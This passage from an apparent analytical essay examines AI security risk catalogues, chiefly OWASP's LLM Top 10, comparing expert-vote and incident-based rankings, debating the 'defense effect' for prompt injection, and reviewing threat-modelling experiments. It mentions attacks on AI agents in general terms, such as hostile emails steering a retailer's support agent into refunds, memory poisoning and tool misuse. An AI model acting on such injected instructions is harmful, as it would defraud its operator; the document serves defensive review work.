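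The danger of form-filling is greater for application developers. If a law made the retailer address the three attacks in ETSI's examples, the team could write "we do not train a model" beside each one and finish in five minutes. The hostile email could still be used to request a refund, and the team would even have missed the data poisoning that the OWASP review found in the retailer's help pages. A longer list would catch more, but it would also add more boxes to fill in and would go out of date, and a law takes much longer to amend than a guidance document. The agencies cited the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list in May 2026, and OWASP replaced it in August.

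Microsoft prefers engineers who understand why a requirement exists to those who treat security as "compliance overhead". That preference is sensible, but the companies that worry regulators most may not share it.

A fixed list of risks probably suits the laboratories better than the retailer. The laboratories share most of the few severe risks they face, and a regulator can compare how each tests for the same one. The retailer's worst problems were an order lookup without a login and a discount on a separate line of its database, and no legislator could have listed the second. The approach of Article 9 seems more promising for applications. It requires the company to identify its own risks and test its controls before launch, and a regulator could then ask to see the tests. The retailer can write "not applicable" beside a list entry without doing any work, but it cannot produce a database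 log of forty attempts to open customer B's order without making them.

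## Do the catalogues contain and rank the failures that occur?

The retailer's team worked through OWASP's ten entries without asking how OWASP had chosen or ranked them. In earlier editions, the order came from practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, OWASP's working group also counted recorded incidents. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, two of the group's leaders, Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson, compare the ranking by incident count with the ranking by vote and find that the two agree so weakly that chance could explain the agreement.

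The incident records have serious faults too, so the comparison may make the experts look worse than they are. A reviewer can still use it, mainly to see which entries not to skip.

### Turning 7,714 records into a ranking

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from four public sources. Three (CVE, GHSA and OSV) are databases of software vulnerabilities, and the fourth, AIAAIC, collects reports of harm and controversy involving AI. The researchers could label 6,639 records, 6,297 from the vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC.

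The working group had 20 candidate entries: the ten from the 2025 list, six new ones, and four narrower ones that it later merged into the older entries. Three language models each classified every record under one candidate or as "out of scope".

A human reviewer then labelled 1,200 of the records, looked at the models' votes and made a final decision on each. These decisions gave estimates of the models' precision (the share of records filed under an entry that belong there) and recall (the share of records belonging there that the models found). Precision was 93% for both prompt injection and supply chain, but 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses.

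With errors that large, raw counts are not much use. Suppose the models file 100 records under an entry with 13% precision. About 13 of them are real. If recall is 50%, the models found only half of the real cases, so the true number is about 26:

true number ≈ labelled number × precision ÷ recall

Lambros and Wilson use a Bayesian version of this correction. It replaces each single figure with a range of plausible values, draws 16,000 combinations from those ranges and ranks the entries under each combination. An entry's incident rank is its median rank across the draws, given with an interval that contains 90% of its ranks.

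The correction is only as accurate as the recall estimates. The researchers had not measured recall on the AIAAIC records for 16 of the 20 entries, so for those the model starts by assuming it is about 1%. At exactly 1%, one AIAAIC record would represent a hundred cases. The assumption makes the intervals suitably wide, but it could also let a few news stories strongly influence the ranking.

### How far the experts and the incidents agree

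Lambros and Wilson measured agreement with Cohen's weighted kappa, which allows for the agreement that two unrelated rankings would show by luck. It also penalises a near miss less than a wide one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the experts' ranking and the ranking based on incidents was 0.20, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The two rankings therefore differed 80% as much as unrelated rankings would. The 90% interval runs from −0.16, which is more disagreement than chance would predict, to 0.57, which is moderate agreement. The calculation used only 17 of the 20 entries, because the records for the other three came almost entirely from one type of source.

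Five candidates account for the widest gaps. The ranks are out of 20, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Candidate entry | Experts | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

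The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools. The interval for prompt injection is so wide that fourth place is still plausible. The interval for misinformation is much narrower, and even its lowest plausible rank by incidents is four places above its highest plausible rank by experts.

Some disagreement would be reasonable even with perfect records, because the survey asked practitioners how important each risk was, while the databases show only how often each one was recorded. A hundred wrong answers about return windows may cost a retailer less than one leaked customer file. An expert would then be right to rank the leak higher, but doing so would still lower kappa.

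### Why the vote nearly always wins

Before applying the weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the incidents, the working group puts both onto a common scale that shows how many standard deviations an entry lies above or below the average. With invented scores for two entries, the sum looks like this:

| | Expert score | Incident score | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.125 |
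| Misinformation | −0.4 | 2.0 | −0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.2 |

In this example, misinformation has far more incidents than prompt injection but still scores well below it overall. Its incident score is 2.3 higher than that of prompt injection, and would have to be 6.0 higher for the two to tie. On a standardised scale with 20 entries, two scores can differ by at most about 6.3, and they differ by that much only if the other 18 are all exactly average. Incident data could therefore almost never overturn a lead this large in the vote.

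According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor, the project leaders defend the weights by arguing that one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgement. That is fair, given the state of the data. But OWASP's page describes the edition's new research as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean that incidents determined the order. Incident counts did not directly affect the ranking of three of the ten entries, including unbounded consumption, whose rise from tenth to sixth was therefore not due to its incident count.

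The blend supports three tiers better than ten separate ranks. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure reach the top three in at least 95% of the draws, and excessive agency, supply chain and data poisoning form a middle group. Unbounded consumption reaches the top five in about a third of the draws. Lambros and Wilson decline to rank the last four because the draws do not separate them, although OWASP numbered them seven to ten.

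A team that runs out of time after the sixth entry would therefore skip misinformation, which might be the second most common problem on the list, even though the analysis does not support that order. The retailer avoided this by reading all ten entries and scoring its own scenarios. Even an accurate ranking across thousands of companies would be a weak guide to the risks at any one of them. The retailer, for example, could rule out vector and embedding weaknesses regardless of their rank.

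### What gets into an incident database

About 95% of the labelled records came from vulnerability databases, and a vulnerability report usually means somebody found a flaw, whether or not it hurt anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding a flaw and actual harm for 487 publicly disclosed events and flaws involving AI agents and other autonomous systems.

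| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm to someone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only two of the 199 responsibly reported flaws had harmed anyone. If the vulnerability reports in OWASP's corpus are similar, the corpus mostly records what researchers looked for and found.

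Of the 81 records in which a generative AI system itself acted and somebody suffered harm, 34 (42%) involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues warn that such shares describe the collection and cannot serve as failure rates, since nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Their employer sells security for agents, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate failures that don't involve an attack.

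Vulnerability databases are poorly suited to recording that 42%. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI problems. Of the policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it and four refused them. For hallucination, one accepted reports and six refused them. Amazon's stated reason for refusing was that such cases have "no clear application security impact". A returns policy invented by a retailer's AI system would also have no security impact, though it would anger a customer.

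The study excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so the retailer would not have qualified. The public would learn of the retailer's failures only if a journalist took an interest. A news story about the three-for-two refunds seems very unlikely, because customers who noticed them would have good reason not to report them.

News-based collections are skewed towards some kinds of failure. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reviewed 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, which is built largely on press reports, and found few involving bias or drift (a model getting worse as the world changes). It attributes this to companies not disclosing such failures.

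Counts also depend on who publishes. In the agent registry, 24% of the records in which a generative system acted involve actual harm, and that share rises to 40% when Kumar and colleagues remove the ten largest sources. Counts of ordinary software flaws have long had this problem. In 2015, a company announced that SQL injection had surged to a three-year high. Jericho (2015) objected in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* that the figures came from CVE, which does not promise to cover every public disclosure. Such a rise may only mean that somebody started cataloguing more thoroughly.

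### Labels, reviewers and voters

The labels in OWASP's study are also open to doubt. They were set by one reviewer, who was also an author of the study. The reviewer's first, blind label differed from the models' consensus in 75% of the 1,200 records, or about 900. After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer overruled them in only 553, so the reviewer dropped a blind label in favour of the models' answer at least about 350 times. The models will sometimes have been right, but their votes influenced the labels used to score them.

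Many of the disputes probably have no right answer. Each record could have only one label, but a fake video of a politician could go under any of three candidates, misinformation, weaponised abuse or cross-modal safety bypass. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently because some taxonomies sort by cause and others by harm. OWASP's candidates include both causes and harms. If an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a file, the cause is prompt injection and the harm is information disclosure. A labeller who picks the harm leaves the incident out of the count for prompt injection.

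Lambros and Wilson also tried the taxonomy on 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled separately. They reproduced 26% of the labels, or about 12 of the 46, and call this modest corroboration. The result is better than guessing among 20 candidates, but they disagreed with the existing labels on about three incidents in four, which is too many to count as corroboration.

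The paper nevertheless describes the expert ranking as "robust". Its evidence is a comparison in which four language models relabelled the test records and none did better than the original labelling. This shows that the incident ranking does not depend much on which of these models does the labelling, but it does not test the expert vote. Three of the four models also appear to be the ones that originally labelled the corpus, and all four date from 2024 or 2025.

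The vote has weaknesses too. About 29 people answered the survey, although Invicti cites the judgement of "hundreds of practitioners". Recent headlines or the previous year's list may have influenced the respondents. Wilson founded the list and Lambros helps lead it, so both have a stake in its reputation. They deserve some credit for publishing the unflattering kappa and the labels that let others recompute the disagreement rates.

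There is also a commercial interest. OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* lists Lambros as a director at Zenity, the agent security vendor. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, said in OWASP's announcement that experts and incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency, the risk closest to Zenity's business. Lambros and Wilson instead give sensitive information disclosure as their example of clear agreement.

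### The defence effect

OWASP has an explanation for why experts put prompt injection first while incidents put it twelfth. Teams fight injection hard, the argument goes, so few clean cases reach a public database, and the low count reflects money spent on defence. OWASP calls this the "defense effect". Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Attackers often try prompt injection on systems in real use.
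2. Defences stop most of those attempts, or stop them from doing harm.
3. Stopped attempts stay out of public databases.
4. Successful attempts get into the databases about as often as other failures do.
5. A risk that would be large without constant defence belongs near the top of the list, even if it currently does little damage.

The third premise is the least likely to be wrong. Kumar and colleagues observe that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and for 390 of their 487 records, the sources contain no information about how the controls performed. The fifth premise is a choice about what a ranking is for, and it is sensible for a team that has not built its defences yet.

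The first is plausible, but a database of flaws doesn't count attempts. The second has mixed support. Two simple controls cut the success rate from about 80% to 15% in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's sandbox, so defences can work. Yet Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful attacks should be getting more common. The two claims are compatible only if the important defences are outside the model, such as a refund service that caps the loss even when someone completely fools the agent.

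The fourth premise is the weakest, because a low count of prompt injections could have at least two other causes. Many companies have nowhere to report a successful injection, and labellers may classify it by the harm it caused. Either could lower prompt injection's rank even if nobody had spent anything on defence.

Incident counts alone cannot settle the matter. A high count would have shown that injection is dangerous, and OWASP takes the low count to show that it is dangerous and well defended. Other evidence could show the defence effect to be false, or at least too small to explain the gap:

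- Companies could compare similar systems with and without defences. If successful injections were equally rare in both, defence could not be the reason.
- Logs of blocked attacks should contain many serious attempts. If they contain few, attackers are simply not trying very often.
- Invicti calls instructions hidden in images, audio and video a "mostly undefended" route. As more systems accept such files, incidents by that route should rise quickly. If they stay rare for a few years, weak defences evidently do not lead to many incidents.
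- A second team could relabel the corpus and allow several labels per record. If prompt injection then rose to third or fourth, the gap would mostly have been an artefact of the labels.

The last of these would be cheap, since the labels and most of the texts are public.

Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 Deep Dive* (2021) notes that injection, the family that includes SQL injection, fell from first place to third that year on OWASP's older list for web applications, although it was "still very much alive". OWASP did not treat programmers' efforts to prevent injection as a reason to keep it first. A defender of the 2026 list could answer that SQL injection has a real fix and prompt injection does not, so prompt injection would return as soon as efforts to prevent it stopped. That is a good answer, but it is based on how the technology works rather than on the incident count.

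The team's own test with hostile emails is better evidence about the retailer's new agent than either ranking, so the dispute matters less to the retailer. A low count of publicly reported incidents is also no reason to worry less, because the agent reads strangers' emails and other companies' defences don't protect it.

### When experts should lead

Persistent memory poisoning and attacks through MCP tools lack recorded incidents for a different reason, which is that they are new. An attack on a feature that few companies used last year cannot have much of a record, and leaving it off a list until it did would mean warning people too late. Wilson says the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP made its first LLM list.

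This is a strong case for giving the experts' vote the most weight, but only at first. In the first year, a new threat and an overrated one look the same because both have plenty of worried experts and hardly any incidents. OWASP could tell them apart later by reducing the vote's weight as an entry ages. It could also check which predictions in the 2023 list came true. If most did, that would support giving the experts' vote 75% of the weight.

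This explanation does not apply to prompt injection, which is the oldest and best-known attack on these systems. The defence effect therefore has to provide nearly all of the explanation.

A high ranking from experts did not guarantee a place on the list, either. Practitioners ranked memory poisoning fourth of the 20 candidates, but the working group left it and the other five new candidates off the published ten. The prompt injection entry now covers instructions stored in memory, and the Agentic Top 10 has a separate entry for memory poisoning. A reviewer who read only the LLM list would not see it listed as a separate risk.

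### How many failures fall under some entry?

The ranking matters only for failures that are on the list. In OWASP's study, 2,394 of the 6,639 labelled records fell outside all 20 candidates. Taken at face value, this means the catalogue misses 36% of the failures that occur.

That reading is almost certainly too harsh. Lambros and Wilson describe these records as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as face recognition that misidentifies people and biased hiring tools. But harms like these come from AIAAIC, which supplied only 342 of the labelled records. Even if all 342 were out of scope, at least 2,052 of the 2,394 came from the vulnerability databases. The researchers had searched these with keywords that catch any mention of "AI" or "machine learning", so most of the records are probably ordinary software flaws in products that happen to involve AI, which a list of LLM risks doesn't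 need to cover.

There is another reason to doubt the figure. According to the paper's limitations section, the base classifier never used the "out of scope" label and assigned every record to an entry, including the roughly 38% of the hand-checked set that fit none. This contradicts the account of 2,394 records being classified as out of scope. If the limitations section is right about the labels used for the ranking, misfiled records inflated the counts for the largest entries, including misinformation.

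Other researchers report much better coverage. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with OWASP's Agentic Top 10 and found at least one matching entry for each of the 451 records within its scope. The remaining 36 records mostly involved machines that do not use generative AI, such as self-driving vehicles. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* fitted all 133 of its cases into its own categories.

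| Study | Catalogue | Records that fit | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambros and Wilson | OWASP's 20 LLM candidates | 4,245 of 6,639 (64%) | Keyword search pulled in unrelated flaws |
| Kumar and colleagues | OWASP Agentic Top 10 | 451 of 487 (93%), or all 451 in scope | The registry excludes deepfakes, most jailbreaks and bias audits |
| *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* | Its own | 133 of 133 (100%) | The taxonomy's creators did the sorting |

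The differences come more from which records the researchers included than from the catalogues. Records from a registry limited to agent failures will fit a list of agent risks better than records found by keyword search. Also, 175 of the 451 matches rest entirely on rules that the researchers wrote for the purpose, with no earlier label from a human curator.

### Looking for what is missing

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) reports several threats beyond MITRE ATLAS's coverage, including the theft of commercial models through their public interfaces, leaks of memorised training data, and a method that uses a model's own preferences between answers to refine an attack step by step. The paper's 93 threats come from incidents in ATLAS (26), the AI Incident Database (12) and the research literature (55).

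The 67 of 93 threats are not necessarily missing from ATLAS, since a threat can appear both there and in a paper. Of the named examples, the theft of a commercial model looks like a new case of a technique ATLAS already lists, extracting a model by querying it. There is a better case for calling the preference method new, although a reviewer might reasonably call it another way to jailbreak a model.

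Foundjem and colleagues used a system built on ChatGPT-4o to extract attack methods from more than 300 articles, and such a system can easily count a new name for a known threat as a new threat. The paper also wrongly lists GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional neural network, a design best known from image recognition. Its list of supposed gaps is worth reviewing at MITRE, but it is not reliable enough to use for calculating a coverage rate.

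Catalogues of remedies have gaps too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) extends MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which researchers built from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. The paper adds four categories to the original four because those did not cover all the ways organisations responded to real incidents. A taxonomy compiled from other frameworks can therefore leave out much of what people do in practice, and the MIT AI Risk Repository could have the same weakness.

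A catalogue can also contain a risk but give it too little attention. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database with the risks in MIT's repository and the risks that developers describe when they publish a model. A language model did most of the sorting and agreed with human labels on the MIT risks 83% of the time.

| Type of risk | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
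|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |

Developers mention malicious use about a fifth as often as it appears among the incidents. But much of it is fraud with fake videos, and a retailer could review its support agent perfectly and still prevent none of it. The misinformation row is more relevant. Researchers mention misinformation half as often as it occurs in the database, a gap in the same direction as the one between OWASP's voters and its incident count, but smaller. Both studies use press reports to some extent, so they could share a bias, but their agreement makes it harder to dismiss OWASP's result as a quirk of labelling.

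Rao and colleagues think researchers are right to worry about social and economic harms, because these take years to appear and rarely make the news. A list that copied the proportions in an incident database would leave out most of these harms.

### Entries that fit and don't help

In nearly all the coverage figures, a failure counts as listed if someone who already knows what happened can find an entry that fits it. A reviewer has to start from the entry and anticipate a failure that has not happened yet, and an entry that fits a past failure can be useless for this.

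*Standardized Threat Taxonomy* put 61% of its cases under "Misuse". A team warned about misuse would learn little more than that people may use the system to do harm. Rao and colleagues give a smaller example, a developer's warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces". The warning covers deepfake fraud and dozens of other harms, but includes no way to prevent any of them.

OWASP's agentic entries are more specific, but a single entry can still cover failures that need different fixes. Kumar and colleagues assign "tool misuse" when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its permissions. Three of the retailer's four scenarios (all but the order leak) meet that definition, but each needed a different fix, and nobody would work out all three from the label alone. The registry's records have 2.14 entries each on average, which helps with searching but is also a sign of how much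 the entries overlap.

The catalogue's editors can add an entry when none fits a failure. If an existing entry is too broad, though, a new one may only add to the overlap, and it is better to add examples and more specific questions to the existing entry. Sometimes adding one word is enough, as "current" was for the retailer's old returns page.

Researchers could measure the difference by requiring the labeller to name the entry that covers a failure and also quote the sentence that would have led a reviewer to its cause. All four of the retailer's scenarios have an entry, but the three-for-two refund would fail this stricter test, while the other three would pass.

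The choice of test also matters when estimating how much a review catches, because coverage and detection rate must be measured with the same test. Suppose 75% of failures count as listed under the strict test, and reviewers find 80% of those and none of the rest, which is 60% of all failures. Under the loose test, every failure counts as listed and reviewers find 60% of them, so the result is the same. But combining 100% coverage from a study that used the loose test with an 80% detection rate from a study that used the strict test would give 80% instead of the correct 60%.

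## Do reviewers find more threats with a catalogue?

The 80% detection rate in that example is invented. Researchers could measure a real one by giving a catalogue to half of a group of reviewers, asking them all to examine the same system, and counting how many of its known threats each half finds. In the closest experiment to this, which concerned an airport control tower, security experts did better with a catalogue. However, only nine took part, and independent graders judged the quality of the threats they reported without counting the ones they missed.

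Experiments with STRIDE have involved about 200 people, all students. In one experiment, students working from a detailed list missed about two thirds of the threats on it that applied.

### The control-tower experiments

Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, compared several ways of assessing security risk and concluded that catalogues can affect how well a method works. Labunets and others tested this in two experiments. *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) reports the experiment with 18 master's students, and *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports the one with air traffic management professionals. A fuller analysis of both experiments followed in 2023.

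All the participants examined a remotely operated tower, where air traffic controllers watch the runway from a distant centre through cameras and other sensors. They had to identify threats, such as an attacker breaking into the network or damaging a camera at the airfield, and suggest controls.

The researchers used two catalogues. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, wrote one for its own field. It has 32 threats on 155 pages and links each threat to controls. The other is a general IT catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls on about 2,500 pages. Participants who got the German catalogue also got a 55-page index.

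The students worked in nine pairs, five with the Eurocontrol catalogue and four with the German one. The 15 professionals worked alone, five with each catalogue and five with neither. Outside industry experts then graded the results from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the experts couldn't tell what the final threats were, and a 5 meant the threats were significant and the controls would work. Counting threats would not have been useful, because anyone can copy them out of a catalogue.

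| Comparison | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue and without | 4 and 5 people | Better threats (p = 0.02) and better controls (p = 0.03) with a catalogue |
| Students with the specific catalogue and with the general one | 5 and 4 pairs | No measurable difference in quality, but students thought the specific one more useful |
| Air traffic staff without security knowledge, with a catalogue, and security experts without one | 6 and 5 people | Inconclusive |

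Every student pair had a catalogue, so the student experiment can't show whether having one helps. That leaves the nine security experts.

Their result is about as strong as nine people could produce. The four catalogue users could occupy 126 different sets of places in a ranking of all nine. If they took the top four, an exact two-sided test would give p = 2/126, or 0.016, which rounds to the reported 0.02. So, if the researchers used that test and nobody tied, every expert with a catalogue got a better grade for threats than every expert without one. But if just one expert without a catalogue, such as an unusually good security engineer, had come first, with the others in the same order, p would have been 0.19 and the result would no longer have been statistically significant.

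The researchers also made 18 comparisons of this kind, covering quality, usefulness and ease of use, for threats and for controls, in each of the three rows above. About one of the 18 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Four did, which is encouraging, although they come in two closely related pairs.

The grades are somewhat unreliable. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the three graders' agreement was 0.45 for threats and 0.47 for controls. They rated six of the 15 professionals as poor but only one of the nine student pairs. This doesn't show that students are better at the task, because the graders expected more of professionals.

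A high grade doesn't mean the list of threats is complete, which is a larger problem for anyone reviewing a system. Someone who described four serious threats well and missed a fifth could still get a grade of 5. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a catalogue improves what experts write down than that it helps them miss fewer threats. It also provides no detection rate to replace the 80%.

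### Why "the same quality" became "inconclusive"

De Gramatica and colleagues reported in the abstract of their 2015 paper that people without security expertise who used catalogues identified threats and controls "of the same quality" as security experts who worked without them. If that were right, the retailer could give OWASP's list to its developers instead of paying for a security engineer.

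By 2023 the researchers were more careful. They tested separately for a difference between the two groups and for equivalence, defined as scores within 0.7 points of each other on the five-point scale. They could establish neither. With six people in one group and five in the other, the tests could easily miss a real one-point difference or real equivalence.

The most likely explanation for the change is that the 2015 claim rested on the absence of a significant difference. This is a common way to overstate a small study, which may be too imprecise to detect a difference that exists.

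The account of the student experiment changed in the same way. The earlier abstract reports "no difference" between the catalogues in actual efficacy. In the later analysis, the equivalence test for threats narrowly failed at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06), so the specific catalogue might still be somewhat better or worse for students. The earlier abstract also says students found the specific catalogue easier to use, but in the later analysis their ease-of-use ratings were equivalent.

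A catalogue may well be the best substitute available to a company that can't get a security expert. The data are compatible with this, but also with a catalogue being a considerably worse substitute.

### Ideas for novices, a check for experts

Before the experiments, the researchers interviewed 20 air traffic experts in four groups of five. On average, they had 17.5 years of work experience, including seven years in risk assessment. The experts disagreed about when to use the catalogue. One wanted to start from a comprehensive list and add to it. Another wanted to brainstorm first and then use the catalogue to check that nothing was missing, and a colleague in the same discussion agreed.

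The researchers concluded that novices use catalogues to get ideas for threats, while experts use them to check ideas they already have or to find standard names that other teams will understand. Participants in all the groups valued the shared vocabulary, including those who had worked without a catalogue.

These uses need different lists. A novice can get lost in 621 threats, and several participants complained about the length of the German catalogue. An expert who is only looking for surprises can skim a long list quickly. The retailer could therefore give OWASP's ten entries to the developers at the start and have the security engineer go through ATLAS at the end. The student experiment supports this only weakly, because students preferred the shorter catalogue but did not do measurably better with it.

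Reviewers can also miss threats with a short list if they read only the titles. One participant with the Eurocontrol catalogue said that reading the titles was enough. Somebody who did that with OWASP's list would see "Improper output handling" and probably not think of an image address that carries customers' details to an attacker, because the useful part of that entry is in its text.

Another participant liked the links from threats to controls because they made choosing a control almost mechanical, which saves time when the standard control fits. But at the retailer, the most important control for the three-for-two refunds was a rule about what the customer had actually paid, which no catalogue would have linked to.

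### How much students miss with STRIDE

The STRIDE experiments come closer to measuring detection, because the researchers marked individual threats as right or wrong. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that reviewers report.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, followed 57 master's students over three years as they analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. The students had three lectures of two and a half hours each, which was more training than most practitioners at Microsoft had. They also had 12 "threat trees", a catalogue of sorts that breaks down broad threats, such as tampering with a data flow, into specific ones.

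Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, asked students to use one of two variants of STRIDE. In one, reviewers look at each element of the diagram separately, and in the other they look at pairs of interacting elements. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with other students and a home monitoring system. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is for the single-element variant.

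| Study | Students | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 in 10 teams | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 in 4 teams | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 in teams | 0.62 and 0.58 | Differed between the variants | 4.35 and 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 in 22 teams | 0.40 and 0.43 | Not measured | 2.5 and 3.57 |

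The speeds in the last column are not directly comparable, because Scandariato and colleagues added up the hours of every team member, while Mbaka and Tuma counted each team's elapsed time. Since nearly all of Mbaka and Tuma's teams were pairs, their students found roughly 1.2 to 1.8 correct threats per person per hour. The 1.8 in the top row also excludes the time spent writing up the threats; including it lowers the figure to 0.9.

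Precision varied a lot, partly because of how the threats were marked. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students left out its description or the assumption behind it, even when they had matched it to the right element. One pair submitted 63 wrong threats, many without any explanation. Without that pair, the average number of wrong threats among the teams that examined single elements would drop from 11.25 to 6.5. Mbaka and Tuma's students also worked in pairs for about two hours, while Tuma and Scandariato's worked in larger teams for about four.

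Low recall is worse than low precision because nobody notices that threats were missed, while incorrect threats mostly waste a few hours of the reviewer's time. In the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' study, the average team found 21 correct threats and missed 39. The best team found 53 and missed two, and the worst found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more.

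The missed threats were all in the trees the students were using. Scandariato and colleagues looked for a threat that everyone had missed and didn't find one. They thought the number of threats overwhelmed the students, especially in denial of service, where the trees have 20 endpoints and the teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder also tended to find more.

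If reviewers found only 36% of listed failures instead of 80%, the review in the earlier invented example would catch about 20% of all failures instead of 37%. This is only an illustration, because an endpoint in a threat tree isn't a failure and working engineers may do better than students. But a company can't assume that its team has checked an entry just because the team's catalogue lists it.

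Scandariato and colleagues' study had no group working without the threat trees, so it can't show how much the trees helped. There is a hint in the third year, when four teams wrote security requirements before and after their STRIDE analysis. Beforehand, all four neglected authentication, although their instructions explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious logins. Some of this improvement must come from repeating the task, but probably not all of it.

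Students also favour some categories over others. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) notes that non-experts tend to report many cases of tampering, denial of service and information disclosure, while experts spread their attention more evenly. Mbaka and Tuma's students reported few threats under elevation of privilege, the category in which the retailer filed the planted refund. A team of novices could therefore list many threats but few of the kind to which an AI agent is most exposed.

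The number of threats found can also mislead because it doesn't show how many are high priority. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial cases. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the same amount of time, but people using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats.

### Does a list narrow attention?

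Some security engineers worry that a reviewer who starts with a list will stop looking once the list is finished. An early item may also pull later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, a team that starts with "prompt injection" might discuss emails all morning and never get to the discount line in the order database.

None of these experiments tested this directly. The control-tower result is mildly reassuring, because experts with a catalogue got better grades than those without. But the graders judged only the threats the experts reported, so they would not have noticed if an expert had overlooked an unusual one.

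Scandariato and colleagues could not have detected the problem, because they counted a threat as correct only if the markers could clearly relate it to an endpoint in one of the trees. They would have counted a student's real threat from outside the trees as a false positive.

Two small pieces of evidence support the worry. A participant in the control-tower experiment who had no catalogue watched colleagues with the long one get lost in it and keep coming back with the same two or three items. In a pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024), all 21 students who could ask a chatbot about a threat took the first advice it gave them. Both behaviours could have other causes, such as tiredness or, for the students, a reasonable belief that the chatbot knew more than they did.

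A fairly simple experiment could settle the question. Researchers would give three groups of reviewers a system with, say, 20 known failures, half of them covered by a catalogue. One group would work without the catalogue, one would read it first, and one would brainstorm for an hour before reading it. If lists narrow attention, the group that reads the catalogue first should find fewer of the ten uncovered failures than the group without it.

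A catalogue can help overall even if it makes reviewers find fewer of the failures it doesn't list. Suppose it lists 70% of the failures, and using it raises detection of those from 60% to 80%. Reviewers then find an additional 14% of all failures (0.7 × 0.2). To cancel that gain, the catalogue would have to lower detection of the unlisted failures by about 47 percentage points (0.14 ÷ 0.3), for instance from 50% to 3%. An effect that large seems unlikely. The loss could more easily outweigh the gain if a system is so unusual that the catalogue lists few of its failures, because the gain would then apply to fewer failures and the loss to more.

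Brainstorming before consulting the catalogue, as some of the air traffic experts preferred, is an easy precaution against fixating on OWASP's ideas, but a team can become just as attached to its own first idea. The retailer could ask the returns desk employee to write down what usually goes wrong before anyone mentions prompt injection.

### From control towers to AI agents

The catalogue experiments, which involved students and professionals, did not concern AI systems and took place years before companies began connecting language models to refund tools. The difference between novices and experts probably also applies to reviews of AI systems, because it concerns how people use long documents, but the size of the benefit may differ.

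A catalogue could help more with AI. An engineer with twenty years of experience in network security may never have seen a program follow instructions in an email, and would need a list for ideas as much as any novice. The researchers deliberately left such experts out of their control-tower experiments because they had concluded from the interviews that a security expert new to a field needs somebody who knows it to give useful advice. So no group in the study resembles an outside security consultant reviewing a company's first AI agent, which must be a common situation.

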